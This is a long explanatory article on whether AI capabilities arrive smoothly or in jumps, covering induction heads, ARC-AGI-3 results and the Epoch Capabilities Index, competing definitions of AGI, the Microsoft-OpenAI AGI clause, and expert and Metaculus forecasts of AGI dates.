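*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers during training. It measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, as a gauge of how much the model gained from the extra context. The gain was under 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) early in training, rose to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A gain of 0.4 nats means that the probability the model gives the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models didn't develop them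 and showed little of the gain.

Two changes happening together do not prove that one caused the other, so the researchers altered the architecture. They gave each head one trainable number, which let it blend the label that other tokens search for with the label of the previous token:

new label = s × own label + (1 − s) × previous token's label

where s lies between 0 and 1. This supplies the missing record within a single layer. One-layer models with the change developed the ability, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. When the researchers removed induction heads from small models made only of attention layers, almost all of the gain from context disappeared.

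The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models, and they acknowledge that the models may have learned at that moment to combine layers in general, which would enable many mechanisms besides induction heads.

The overall error showed only a small bump, because it averages over many tokens and most of them do not repeat an earlier pattern. If an ability improves 2 percent of predictions by one nat each, the average falls by only 0.02 nats. Some predictions also get worse. For example, in one passage, after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", the models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter". The bump was still unusual, since the researchers say the effect of learning arithmetic would be far too small to see on the same curve.

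Abrupt learning can produce a smooth average. Barez and colleagues describe a theory in which models learn many separate skills, each suddenly, at times that depend on how often the training text requires them. In this theory, the total error falls smoothly because the sudden improvements happen at different times.

A sudden jump in performance can also hide gradual change inside a network. In a phenomenon called grokking, a small network trained on arithmetic memorizes its examples, fails on new ones for a long time and then quickly learns to solve them. The general method grows gradually inside the network during the period of failure. Induction heads may also form less suddenly than they appear to. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that a small model's error dropped abruptly as they formed, but according to Barez and colleagues, many heads in such experiments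 improve gradually and their combined effect looks sudden.

Induction heads are good evidence that a small architectural change can let a model do something it couldn't do at any width. They are weaker evidence about today's systems, which already have enough layers to form them. Anyone who expects another such jump would need to identify a mechanism that current architectures cannot form at any size.

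### Two measures of the same releases

In 2026, two measures of the same progress gave very different results. The best scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the standard harness rose from almost zero to well over half in six months. The table combines results from *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

| Model | Score with the standard harness |
|---|---|
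| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number per model, shows no such leap. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI has estimated the trend since 2024 at 14 and at 15 points a year, so Astra arrived only about a month ahead of the trend.

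ARC-AGI-3's scoring helps explain the steep rise, because it squares efficiency and gives later levels more weight. A system also has to complete the levels in order. To save money, the testers stop a system if it takes more than five times as many actions on a level as a human usually does, and it scores zero for that level.

An invented example shows how these rules combine. Suppose a game has five levels, a system completes each level it reaches with probability q, and its efficiency is r times the human baseline. Its expected score is

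r² × (q + 2q² + 3q³ + 4q⁴ + 5q⁵) / 15

The score is 0.4 percent when q and r are both 0.3, 7 percent when both are 0.6, and 56 percent when both are 0.9. Two equal steps in ability therefore produce roughly the observed rise from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. The models may not have improved in equal steps, but the scores alone cannot rule it out.

Recordings of the games show that models with near-zero scores had partial abilities. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had learned by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two, and it scored zero. GPT-5.5 often thought of the right idea without acting on it. Both models would have scored well above zero on a measure of correct observations.

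However, ARC Prize also saw a more abrupt change. Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even after they learned to solve the games. The foundation calls Astra a "step-function change". If understanding comes all at once in each game, equal steps in q and r are the wrong description, and part of the leap is real.

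The ECI removes much of this steepness by design. Ho and colleagues developed its method, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the steepness of the curve. A computer finds the values that best fit the known scores, which in the study were 1,324 results from 179 models. When C equals D, the model scores 50 percent. If the tasks in a benchmark are about equally hard, α is large and scores rise quickly from near zero to near 100 percent as C increases.

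At 16 points a year, the ECI rises by about 8 points in six months. That would raise a score from 0.5 percent to 63 percent on a benchmark with an α of 0.73 per point, but only to 1.1 percent on one with an α of 0.1. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore compatible with ordinary progress on the index if the games have a steep curve, though these numbers are an illustration and not a measurement of that curve.

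The calculation does not use release dates, so the method does not force the index to rise steadily. By this measure, progress roughly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on the scale of the original study. In tests with invented data, the method usually detected a doubling within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38 percent of cases where none had happened.

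A single index can still miss an important change, because it will hardly move if a new model gains one valuable ability that few benchmarks test. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that companies' models have different strengths. ARC-AGI-3 has the opposite weakness, since improvement in one kind of skill can make its score jump. According to TNW, Astra scored 61 at its release on a separate index from the company Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. Astra had improved at long office tasks but got worse at banking support and scientific programming.

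### Thresholds in practical use

Smooth measures are usually better for forecasting, but a system's value often depends on getting a whole task right. A sum with one wrong digit gets most of the credit under token edit distance but is useless in a company's accounts. So even if a jump disappears under another measure, its practical effects may still be sudden.

Suppose a job takes a person two hours, and checking an AI system's attempt takes half an hour. If the attempt fails, the person has to do the job anyway, so letting the system try first saves time only if it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. For a 50-step job, that requires about 97.3 percent reliability per step. A system that improves from 97 to 98 percent therefore goes from wasting the person's time to saving it. This supports the argument on the If Anyone Builds It site that you can't tell from a steady line which height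 matters.

But different jobs have different thresholds. With the same costs, a 10-step job becomes worth handing over at 87 percent reliability per step, and a 200-step job at 99.3 percent. AI use would then spread through the economy job by job. A sudden effect would require many jobs to have similar thresholds, or one job, such as AI research, to be important enough to change everything else.

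A leap on one benchmark also doesn't show that a system has crossed many practical thresholds. ARC Prize argues that AI agents at work will face unfamiliar websites and company tools, and will fail there in the same ways they fail in ARC Prize's games. That is plausible, but the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and Astra's mixed results elsewhere suggest that success in the games carries over only partly.

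An AI system may become useful for misuse much earlier than a test suggests, because someone who can retry many times and recognize a success does not need a reliable system. At a success rate of 0.5 percent, a safety test of 100 attempts would probably record no successes, but a thousand independent attempts would have a better than 99 percent chance of producing at least one.

Forecasters can partly correct for this. Barez and colleagues describe a method that uses a small sample of queries to estimate the risk of rare harmful answers across up to a thousand times as many queries. Another method gives small models extra training on a task, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. Researchers could use the size of that shift to predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times the compute, or about one year of growth at the recent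 rate. Signals from inside a network might give earlier warning, but in nearly all published cases researchers identified the signal only after seeing the ability appear.

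## What people mean by AGI

People argue about AGI more than any other threshold, but they have no agreed test for it. Some definitions are based on the range of a system's cognitive skills, and others on how efficiently it learns, how much paid work it can do, or how it ranks against skilled people. The same model can therefore count as AGI under one definition and fall far short under another.

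### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and could take over almost any industrial or military task that needs human intelligence. The phrase did not spread. A few years later Shane Legg, a future co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the same phrase to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as the title for a book on machines with broad abilities.

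In the Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser describes Goertzel as part of a small group that kept working on thinking machines through the 1990s, when interest in AI was low. The group expected machines to go well beyond people, and Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Many people have since come to use "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence, or even consciousness.

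Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, distinguishes the range of tasks a system can attempt from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models wrote badly but could attempt almost anything that someone could put into words. On this basis, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than a person despite having read far less. Because their definitions differ, he and Agüera y Arcas could disagree about whether a model is AGI even if they agreed on all the facts about it.

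### Ten cognitive abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most detailed definitions, counting an AI as AGI if it matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures this using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists developed from over a century of test results by grouping tests on which the same people tend to do well. The definition covers ten abilities, each worth 10 percent, and a total of 100 percent means AGI.

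| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and geometry | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
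| Long-term memory storage | Summarize the ending of a draft read yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recall facts without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognize a shape after someone has rotated it | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Tell whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

A third of the 30-point gain came from images and sound, on which GPT-4 had scored nothing. Neither model could store new long-term memories.

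The totals depend on weighting the ten abilities equally, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as only one reasonable choice. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20 percent each, and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40 percent, GPT-5 would score 74 percent. If the three memory abilities counted for 20 percent each instead, it would score 44 percent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, notes that the psychological theory fixes the list of abilities, but whoever applies it has to choose the weights and the rule for combining the scores.

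According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues' definition leaves out six physical or sensory ones. They also leave out specialized knowledge that employers pay for, and they say that the score does not directly predict automation. A system can score 100 percent without acting on its own initiative. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* criticizes them for not saying whether performing well when prompted is enough.

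Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of workarounds, such as using a very long context to make up for a model's inability to store memories. They think this fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. Dario Amodei expects long contexts to replace much of what people learn on the job, so he might answer that a score of zero for memory storage exaggerates the practical problem.

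### How an average can hide a failure

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 percent overall and still be unable to remember anything new, so they recommend publishing the individual scores alongside the total. Whether such a system counts as AGI depends on how one combines those scores.

Suppose a typical well-educated adult scores 100 on each of the ten abilities, and a hypothetical system scores 180 on general knowledge, 70 on vision and 10 on storing memories. The system's other seven scores are 170, 150, 130, 120, 110, 100 and 100.

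| Rule for calling the system AGI | Result | AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| The average is at least 100 | 114 | Yes |
| More than half of the abilities are at 100 or above | 8 of 10 | Yes |
| The average is at least 85 when no ability can count for more than 100 | 88 | Yes |
| The weakest ability is at least 100 | 10 | No |

In a plain average, superhuman knowledge can make up for a memory that hardly works. Hendrycks and colleagues prevent this by capping each ability's contribution at 10 percent of the total score. A system can then reach 100 percent only if it has no gaps, so their test for AGI is effectively a weakest-skill rule, even though they calculate the score as a sum. Using the sum and using the weakest skill give different answers only if someone treats 85 or 90 percent as close enough to AGI.

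Many well-educated adults have a poor sense of rhythm or direction, so they would also fail a strict weakest-skill rule. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a score of 100 percent describes a person who has mastered everything in the tests, which is more than a college degree implies.

### Efficiency of learning

In 2019, François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any skill by training it on enough data. ARC Prize therefore defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

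To satisfy this definition, a system would have to learn unfamiliar tasks from no more experience than people need. Because the definition covers "any skill", a system that learned every game in minutes but could never learn to calm a frightened patient would fail. Skills that a system already has don't count. A model that had mastered every existing job during training but was slow to learn new ones would not qualify, even though it could transform the economy.

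The result also depends on which resources one counts when measuring how efficiently a system learns. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, with the harness that preserved its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used about 52 percent fewer actions per level than the human baseline. By that measure it learns more efficiently than people do. But its run at maximum effort cost roughly $315 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed. It estimates that the energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Counting actions also ignores everything a player learned before the game began, which for Astra includes far more text than any person could read.

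### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Unlike the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, this one requires autonomy and measures performance at work. Because it requires outperforming humans only at "most" of this work, a system with very uneven abilities could qualify, even if it were useless at nearly half of that work.

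The charter does not say how to measure "most". Suppose we measure it by wages, and 60 percent of a country's wages go to office work and 40 percent to physical work. A system that outperforms people in every office job but cannot do physical work would be AGI there, but not in a country with the opposite shares. Counting hours or tasks instead of wages could change the answer again. The answer could also change without any progress in AI, because wages for a kind of work may fall once machines can do it cheaply.

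In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, objects that the standard favours productivity over care, ethical judgement and social knowledge. She adds that what counts as valuable depends on what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". Johnson asks which humans OpenAI means, and whether the systems may use tools and extra software.

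The standard is still useful for questions about jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues treat economic replacement as a milestone separate from AGI. They use the name "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They also give separate names to AI that can cause pandemics, wage cyberwar or conduct AI research without people, and they say that some of these could arrive before AGI. A government that waited for AGI could therefore prepare too late for the dangers that worry it most.

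### Levels instead of a threshold

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at DeepMind proposed several levels of AGI. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They rate breadth separately, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow, while a chatbot is emerging but general.

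Morris and colleagues placed the leading chatbots of 2023 at the "emerging" level. The chatbots were competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays, but not at most. The "competent" level is closest to what many people had meant by AGI, but DeepMind's later safety plan focuses on systems at the 99th percentile. Two people who follow this scheme could therefore use "AGI" for systems of very different ability.

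The levels cover non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, but Morris and colleagues left the exact list of tasks to a future benchmark. Because a system's level depends on its performance across most tasks, the hypothetical system above could rate highly despite its bad memory, unless the evaluator treated learning as essential. Levels make it easier to describe partial progress, but they don't settle how broad a system has to be, and people can repeat the same argument over each new boundary.

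### The claims of 2026

In March 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI was already here. According to R&D World, he meant an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app's popularity soon fades. He said there was zero chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia. A single lucky product would meet his definition, so his claim was much weaker than it sounded.

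Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more cautious that spring and said he was "70 to 80% there". He expected AGI within a couple of years, as AI that could do almost any intellectual task on a computer but would still fail at some things people find easy. He went further at the launch of Astra in September, saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might later date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to Astra itself. In an interview he added, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

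Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that Brockman was making a claim about history, not reporting that Astra had passed a test. Similarly, people now see the first smartphone as the start of an era, even though it lacked most features of today's phones. Nobody can check such a claim until years later.

Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September, this time without a definition. Gary Marcus replied within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

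Astra achieved its most striking result on ARC Prize's games, but the foundation declined to call it AGI. It had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. It regards Astra as meaningful progress, but points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, also doubted that Astra was AGI. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He thinks there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because AGI is supposed to be general.

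*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These include Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home. The society found evidence on several of the proposed dimensions, but nobody had tested Astra directly on others. For the Imitation Game, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

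Astra's published results are also uneven. OpenAI reports 97.6 percent on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4 percent on another test, AutomationBench. AGI Society also warns about combining the achievements of separate systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem in fluid mathematics, but a more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra only helped to formalize and verify the proof.

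Marcus preferred the test from a bet he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. It consists of ten tasks, and they regard success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering a new video game within hours, converting written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum discussion, quotes Marcus as saying after Astra's release that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

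Forrester, a consultancy, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. The definition he co-wrote with Hendrycks and colleagues requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult, but several of the bet's ten tasks look more like superintelligence. The criticism is fair for the Nobel-level discoveries, which almost no human could make. But Marcus agreed to the tasks before he co-wrote that definition and well before Huang's claim, so he did not invent them to exclude Astra. Astra's work on the ARC games and the fluid mathematics proof comes close to two of the tasks, but the bet requires more than doing well in one set of games and helping to check one proof.

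Any fixed list is also weak because developers can prepare for it. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test", in which a human judge designs the tasks and reveals nothing to the system in advance. Surprise tasks would make generality harder to fake, but the verdict would depend on the judge. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes how tests can overrate or underrate ability. The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from people around him, while other test-takers seem stupid only because they don't understand the procedure. The harness that deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning likewise made the model seem less capable than it was.

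### The clause in the Microsoft-OpenAI agreement

The definition of AGI also had financial consequences for several years. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that the companies then needed a more concrete definition than the charter's to know when the licence would end.

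In December 2024, The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accounts of this threshold differ. In the report that Willison quotes, the ability to generate the profits is enough. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* describes the threshold as $100 billion in profit that a model has actually generated. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents the profit as a condition added to the charter's wording.

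The $100 billion threshold made the definition easier to apply, but it measures earnings instead of ability. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow products such as the iPhone earn billions without being generally intelligent. The threshold could also exclude systems that are generally intelligent. If several companies built equally capable systems and competed on price, every system might match people at everything without any of them earning $100 billion.

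In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, and also Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods if these had not already expired in 2030. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last only until AGI, but it would keep access to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even after AGI, so a declaration could no longer cut it off completely.

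In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. Two months later they removed the clause. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI's revenue-share payments to it now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position saying the company "gave up exclusivity in return for certainty".

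The clause had been gone for more than four months when Brockman said that OpenAI had reached AGI. If it had still applied, a formal declaration of AGI would have put billions of dollars at stake, and a panel would have had to decide what the term meant. Without it, he could give his opinion without contractual consequences.

Other companies have also begun to use the term in formal documents. In *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, Caporal reports a count by the investment company The Motley Fool of filings with the American financial regulator from January 2023 to 14 October 2026. In these filings, 29 companies used "AGI", "superintelligence" or a related term about their own business, and 21 of them had started after June 2025. Fourteen described such AI as an opportunity and six as a risk, although investors had no agreed definition of these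 terms.

### Whether to drop the term

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to the CBS News article *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*. He has since called it an "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reports. Some researchers had already argued for abandoning the term.

In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the word creates an illusion of consensus, because people who want very different things appear to share a goal. The word can also make a choice of values look like a technical matter, and let researchers put off deciding what a system is for. They want researchers to state specific goals and accept that the field has many. Marcus gives AlphaFold 3 as an example of what this could mean in practice. This DeepMind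 system, which predicts the structure of molecules, is highly specialized and very useful to biologists.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different argument in *AGI Is Not a Milestone*, also from 2025. They argue that no level of AI capability would be as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion or have such immediate consequences. Businesses need years to reorganize around a new technology, so even a system that met some definition of AGI would affect the economy slowly. If one defines AGI by its economic effects instead, people can recognize it only long afterwards. In either case, an announcement that AGI has arrived gives companies and governments little idea of what to do.

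Yann LeCun rejects the word "general" and prefers to speak of human-level AI. He argues that human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general because people can't imagine the problems they are unable to think about. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A brain cannot solve every possible problem, but it can learn an enormous range of things it did not evolve to do. Hassabis's distinction answers the objection to the word but doesn't specify how large the range must be.

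Hendrycks and colleagues respond to the vagueness of "AGI" by defining it precisely. They also name related milestones separately, which helps answer Narayanan and Kapoor. An AI that could do all of AI research without people might well have sudden consequences, and a government could prepare for that ability without deciding what AGI is.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, has observed that a vague goal can seem clear while it is far off and become disputed when it is reached. In 2010, people could use "AGI" without a precise definition to distinguish a recognizable ambition from programs that only played chess or filtered spam. The term becomes less useful as systems get closer to AGI, because different definitions then give different answers about real models. The dispute over Astra therefore suggests that AI has come close enough for the choice of definition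 to matter, and is poor evidence that the term never meant anything. When the choice of definition matters, there is good reason to name the specific ability in a contract or a law.

### How a pass mark creates an event

Under a pass-or-fail definition, AGI arrives on a particular day even if the system improves steadily. Suppose all ten abilities of the invented system have been rising by 10 points a year and will continue to do so. Its plain average passed 100 about 17 months ago. A year ago, a sixth ability reached the human level, which satisfied the rule that more than half must do so. The capped average passed 85 within the past year. The weakest ability will reach 100 in nine years. Each of these dates could justify a headline that AGI had arrived, but the system would not be noticeably better on any of them than it was the week before.

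The same definitions can also hide a real jump. If a new idea suddenly raised the system's memory score from 10 to 100, the system could learn a job the way a new employee does. But its plain average would rise only from 114 to 123, and it would already have counted as AGI by that measure. It would still fail the weakest-skill rule because its vision score would remain at 70.

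## How the definition moves the forecast date

People who forecast AGI have to choose a definition, and a stricter one usually gives a later date. Researchers have seen how large this effect can be by asking similar groups differently worded questions. In one survey, two descriptions of what sounds like the same achievement led to forecasts 69 years apart.

### Every task or every occupation

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Some answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence" and others about "full automation of labor". High-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions concern what is feasible, not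 what employers adopt.

The combined answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be better at every task by 2047, but didn't reach 50 percent for automating every occupation until 2116. The dates for a 10 percent chance were much closer together, at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

The gap is odd because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do everything a nurse does better and more cheaply than the nurse, they can presumably do the job. "Every task" also includes things that nobody gets paid for, so that milestone should, if anything, come later. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, quotes the survey's researchers as confused by the result. He adds that the two dates would leave two human generations in which machines do AI research better and more cheaply than people but still can't do at least one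 occupation.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, attributes the later date to a requirement for economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts asked about feasibility, so this explanation holds only if respondents overlooked the wording. Some may have, and the survey's researchers mention that possibility along with several others. People may picture physical work when they think of an occupation but not when they think of a task. Respondents asked about occupations had also just estimated dates for particular jobs, which may have reminded them how hard some jobs are.

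The gap remained in AI Impacts' next survey, which was run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports the new dates as 2042 and 2098.

| Year of survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
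| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Between 2022 and 2023, the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier, while the date for every task moved only 13. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys doesn't obviously explain why the date for jobs moved so much more than the date for the tasks they consist of. Probably few respondents had a settled view about the next century. The two dates were already far apart in the first survey of the series, conducted in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median answer of 100 years for every occupation and about 45 years for every task.

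Part of the precision comes from the analysis. Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. Suppose someone gives a 10 percent chance within 10 years, 20 percent within 20 and 35 percent within 50. None of these answers reaches 50 percent, so the date at which the chance does depends on the curve. That date is 80 years away if the yearly chance is constant and matches the last answer, but about 100 years away with a log-normal curve, which rises quickly and then flattens. Adamczewski also pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, which makes sense if both questions concern the same event but hides the disagreement between the two sets of answers.

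The December 2024 survey is the newest in the series, but its answers are nearly two years old, and its respondents had not seen GPT-5, let alone GPT-6 Astra. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* analyzes answers from that many people. About 10 percent of the 19,874 invitations brought a response, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey think staff of leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

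### Two lists of tests on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, avoids much of the vagueness by listing concrete tests. It has one question about the first "weakly general" AI system and another about the first "general" one. For each, users forecast when someone will develop, test and publicly announce a single system that can pass all of that question's tests.

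| | "Weakly general" | "First general" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind once set for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on questions about what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Technical skill | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American school exam, from pictures of the pages | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
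| Learning or physical skill | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |
| Unity | Explain its own answers and play | Explain its own answers and actions |

In late July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for the weakly general system, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the general one, from about 1,900. Both groups used the same site and had much the same information, so most of the gap of just over four years must come from the different lists of requirements.

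The model car test is probably the main reason the general system has a later date. Language models already do well on school mathematics and MMLU, but robots still struggle with fiddly assembly, and only the general system's list requires a robot. The medians alone cannot confirm this explanation, but Metaculus could check it by asking forecasters for a separate date for each test, since a system qualifies only when it has passed all of them.

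Neither list mentions employment, so a system could build the model car and pass every exam without being able to do an accountant's job for a month. Conversely, a system could run a profitable company and still fail because nobody had connected it to a robot arm. Someone also has to run the tests, which adds a delay, since companies have little commercial reason to measure how many rooms of a 1984 video game their latest models can explore.

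Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecasting site needs events it can check, which narrows its definition of AGI and probably makes its dates earlier than those in expert surveys. They also report that the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The list of tests did not change over that period, so the shift mostly reflects what forecasters learned about AI.

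### When a panel decides

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists every month, along with members of the public. The survey's AGI question from spring 2026 sets a much higher standard than either Metaculus list. AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panel must agree that such a system exists.

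The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. On the condition that it does, the median year was 2050, and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, gave 2047. It would be a mistake to read 2050 as the year in which the experts see even odds of AGI. If a single person held both median views, that person's chance of AGI by 2050 would be

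0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

or 40 percent. Even odds would come only when the conditional chance reached 62.5 percent, some time after 2050. The two medians may belong to different people, so the calculation is approximate, but a headline that drops the 80 percent condition makes the panel look more confident than it was.

The word "every" matters at least as much as the 90th percentile, because a single office occupation in which people still did better would delay the date. The vote can delay it further, since a panel could argue for years about a system, as experts already do about Astra.

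Forecasts of how people will vote are also easy to misreport. *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, states that the average expert gave a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, meaning AI that writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer. A commenter objected that this misrepresented the answers. The panel had forecast what share of its own members would later choose each description of progress. A panelist could be certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" without believing that rapid progress has a one in four chance.

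The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower milestone that it calls an automated coder, an AI that could replace all the programmers at a company trying to build AGI. Such an AI could still be hopeless at law, teaching or medicine. The group treats it as the point when AI research might start to speed up greatly, and separately forecasts systems that match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. An automated coder in 2029 would therefore be compatible with the institute's panel's median of 2050, although most people who expect the coder that early also expect the other abilities to follow well before then.

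### The same trend with different thresholds
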